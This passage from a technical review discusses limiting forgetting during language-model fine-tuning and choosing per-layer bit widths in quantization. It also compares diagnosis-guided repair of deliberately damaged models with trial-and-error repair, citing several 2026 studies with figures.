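A penalty on 1 − Ω would favour the harmful second movement over the first, which improves the prediction. On BBQ, the penalty may have blocked harmless movements and left harmful ones, or pushed training towards harmful ones, but Lin and Sun did not measure the directions of the movements.

A model can also stop using its features as it did before, even though the features stay largely intact. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a fast change in behaviour from a slow drift in internal representations. After the behaviour changes but before the representations drift far, other prompts can still bring out an ability that seems lost. Qwen's result on SQuAD might be an example.

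An alternative is to penalize changes in the output probabilities instead of the features. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), training a model to stay close to its own earlier outputs (self-distillation) substantially reduced the forgetting of facts. A penalty on the weights left forgetting near 10 percentage points, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning, unless it was strong enough to impair learning. Lin and Sun did not use self-distillation as a baseline.

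### Giving sensitive layers more bits

The proposed repair for a change in shape after quantization is to give more bits to the layers that cause it. The bound does not identify those layers, so developers have to estimate each layer's sensitivity, or how much damage rounding it does. *MXSens* (2026) rounds one layer at a time and measures the error in the model's final output. *FAMPWQ* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also rounds one layer at a time, but measures the change in the squared gradients of that layer's weights. *A Layer Importance Metric for Quantization Accounting for the Speed–Quality Trade-off* (Safronov, 2026) combines the error in a component's own output with the speed gained by rounding it.

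An allocation moves bits from tolerant layers to sensitive ones. *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (2026) found that going from 4 bits to 3 multiplied a layer's estimated damage by about five, whichever layer it was. If the same factor applies between 5 bits and 4, moving a bit between two 4-bit layers of equal size divides the damage in one by five and multiplies the damage in the other by five. When rounding causes 10 units of damage in the sensitive layer and 1 in the other, the move lowers the total from 11 units to 10/5 + 1 × 5 = 7. When the damage is 3 units and 1, the same move raises the total from 4 to 5.6. The move reduces total damage only when one layer is more than five times as sensitive as the other.

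Real differences can be much larger. In the same study, sensitivity scores varied 41-fold across the layers of GPT-2 and 135-fold across the layers of Mistral. But which layers are most sensitive depends on the model and on the measure. The scores peaked at block 3 of 12 in GPT-2 and in the final layers of Mistral. *MXSens*, however, found the early layers most sensitive in Mistral and in Llama models, and the middle layers most sensitive in Qwen1.5-7B. A sensitivity profile from another model, or even from another study of the same model, is therefore a poor basis for an allocation.

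Sensitivity also changes with the bit allocation. In a 3-bit version of Llama 3 8B, *ScaleBITS* (2026) found sensitivity concentrated in the second and last layers when all layers had the same precision. The profile was much flatter after the method redistributed the bits, so it is worth measuring sensitivity again before moving more bits.

#### A worked allocation

Safronov's work on Gemma-3-1B shows the whole process, with speed as the goal. The first step was to calculate a signal-to-noise ratio for each feed-forward layer,

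SQNR = 10 log₁₀ (‖y‖² / ‖y − y′‖²)

where y is the layer's output with its original weights and y′ is the output with 8-bit weights. At 20 decibels, the squared error is 1% of the squared output. The outer layers had higher ratios than the middle ones, whose weights included more outliers. Safronov therefore started with the five layers at each end, rounding both their weights and their inputs to 8 bits, and then tried wider sets.

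| Parts in 8 bits | Tokens per second | Speed relative to 16 bits | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 380.5 | 1.000 | Reference |
| 10 outer feed-forward layers | 393.5 | 1.031 | Good |
| Head | 407.5 | 1.071 | Excellent |
| 10 outer layers and head | 422.1 | 1.110 | Good |
| 20 outer layers and head | 439.9 | 1.156 | Degraded |
| All 26 layers and head | 453.3 | 1.191 | Degraded |

The degraded versions repeated one token endlessly after a sentence or two. The best usable version was 11% faster than the original. In the abstract, the 0.85% rise in perplexity mentioned earlier is for this version, but in the body of the paper it is for the head alone. The evidence for the combination's quality is therefore mainly its "good" rating.

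The experiment shows that this allocation works, but not that the sensitivity profile was needed to find it. Safronov did not round ten middle layers for comparison, and rounding 20 layers may have failed only because it changed more layers than rounding ten.

#### How much the allocation matters

Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, choose between 2 and 8 bits for each group of layers based on the effect on the output. They estimate this sensitivity with Shapley values, which partly account for the interactions between layers described earlier, including offsetting.

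A version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaging 5.59 bits per weight had a KL divergence of 0.004 from the original and a mean total variation of about 0.006. By Felicio's conversion, roughly 0.6% of top-ranked tokens would change.

They also found that fitting the rounding grid to the weights gave a large gain without any diagnosis. If a layer's weights run from −0.8 to 1.2, a grid centred on zero has to run from −1.2 to 1.2, which leaves a sixth of its range unused. Its steps are 20% larger than those of a fitted grid, and the variance of the rounding error is 44% larger. To keep total variation at 0.01 or less, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct needed 5.5 bits per weight with fitted grids and 7.0 with centred grids, even though the method allocated bits by sensitivity in both cases.

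A more precise diagnosis may add little. *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* compared two ways of scoring layers in Mistral. At an average of 3 bits, the better method lowered perplexity only from 5.302 to 5.268, and at 6 bits the choice of method hardly mattered.

### Diagnosis compared with trial and error

No published study appears to have compared repairs chosen using PRISM's terms with repairs found by trial and error. The closest experiments used planted faults. A direct test would give both approaches the same variant, number of trials and extra storage, then compare the repaired models on new text.

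In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026) damaged two feed-forward layers in small language models. Each repair removed one direction from selected columns of a weight matrix, and the methods differed in how they chose the layers, columns and direction. The table shows accuracy at completing sentences with the right adjective, averaged over three planted faults.

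| Method | SmolLM2 | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.0% | 70.3% | 76.6% |
| Damaged model | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random search | 39.6% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Bayesian search | 74.5% | 0% | 76.6% |
| Fixed diagnostic rule | 74.5% | 66.1% | 54.2% |
| Language model with feedback | 74.5% | 65.6% | 76.6% |

Random search had five trials and did much worse than the language model, which inspected the damaged network and usually needed only three. The Bayesian search also used diagnosis, shortlisting layers from measurements of the weights and activations. Diagnosis clearly helped here, although random search also covered a wider range of edits, so the comparison isn't exact. Another diagnostic rule picked the damaged layers in Pythia but still scored zero, because the repair also depends on the direction and the columns.

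Bolla and colleagues also trained the damaged models with LoRA on 32 examples, without any diagnosis. This gave task scores of 87.0% on SmolLM2 and 89.6% on Qwen2.5, both higher than the original models' scores, but 0% on Pythia. However, the training also changed how SmolLM2 and Qwen2.5 responded to unrelated factual prompts. The KL divergence from the original on these prompts was above 2 nats for both models, compared with less than 0.01 after the targeted repair. Repairing the models before training them gave the best task scores on all three.

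Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, but with vision models. They planted faults such as flipped filters or reordered channels and asked an AI agent to find and undo them. The repair succeeded in 115 of the 124 runs where the agent's diagnosis was correct, and in none of the 13 where it was wrong.

For trial and error, they used a program that tried every repair script in a library, alone and in pairs. It matched the agent on faults that the library covered, and usually did much worse on others. They then used what they had learned from the agent's solutions to write a better script, which repaired 30 of 48 faulty models, against 33 for the agent. On five new kinds of fault, the script repaired 4 of 15 models and the agent repaired all 15. Diagnosis was therefore most useful when nobody had anticipated the fault.

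Activation statistics from the intact model also helped. For one type of model, the agent repaired 8 of 12 faults with them and 4 of 12 without them. Anyone comparing a variant with its base can collect these statistics from the base. But three scripts that used the same statistics repaired none of the 12 faults, so knowing where the activations deviate isn't enough by itself to repair the model.

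Results on naturally occurring faults are weaker. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) studied models that fail when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. In Llama 3, where the failures were easiest to localize, fine-tuning only the diagnosed layers corrected 11.3% of them. A repair can also succeed without a confirmed diagnosis. *EvalRx* (2026), a system that proposes and tests explanations for a model's errors, raised accuracy on an audio test from 43.0% to 60.2% even though none of its explanations was confirmed.

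With quantization, unlike the planted faults, a complete repair is always available, because the developer has the base's weights and can restore any part of them by using more storage. Trial and error then takes fairly little work, since testing the head and three groups of layers requires only four partly restored models. A diagnosis is more useful when there are hundreds of layers to choose from and each trial is slow.
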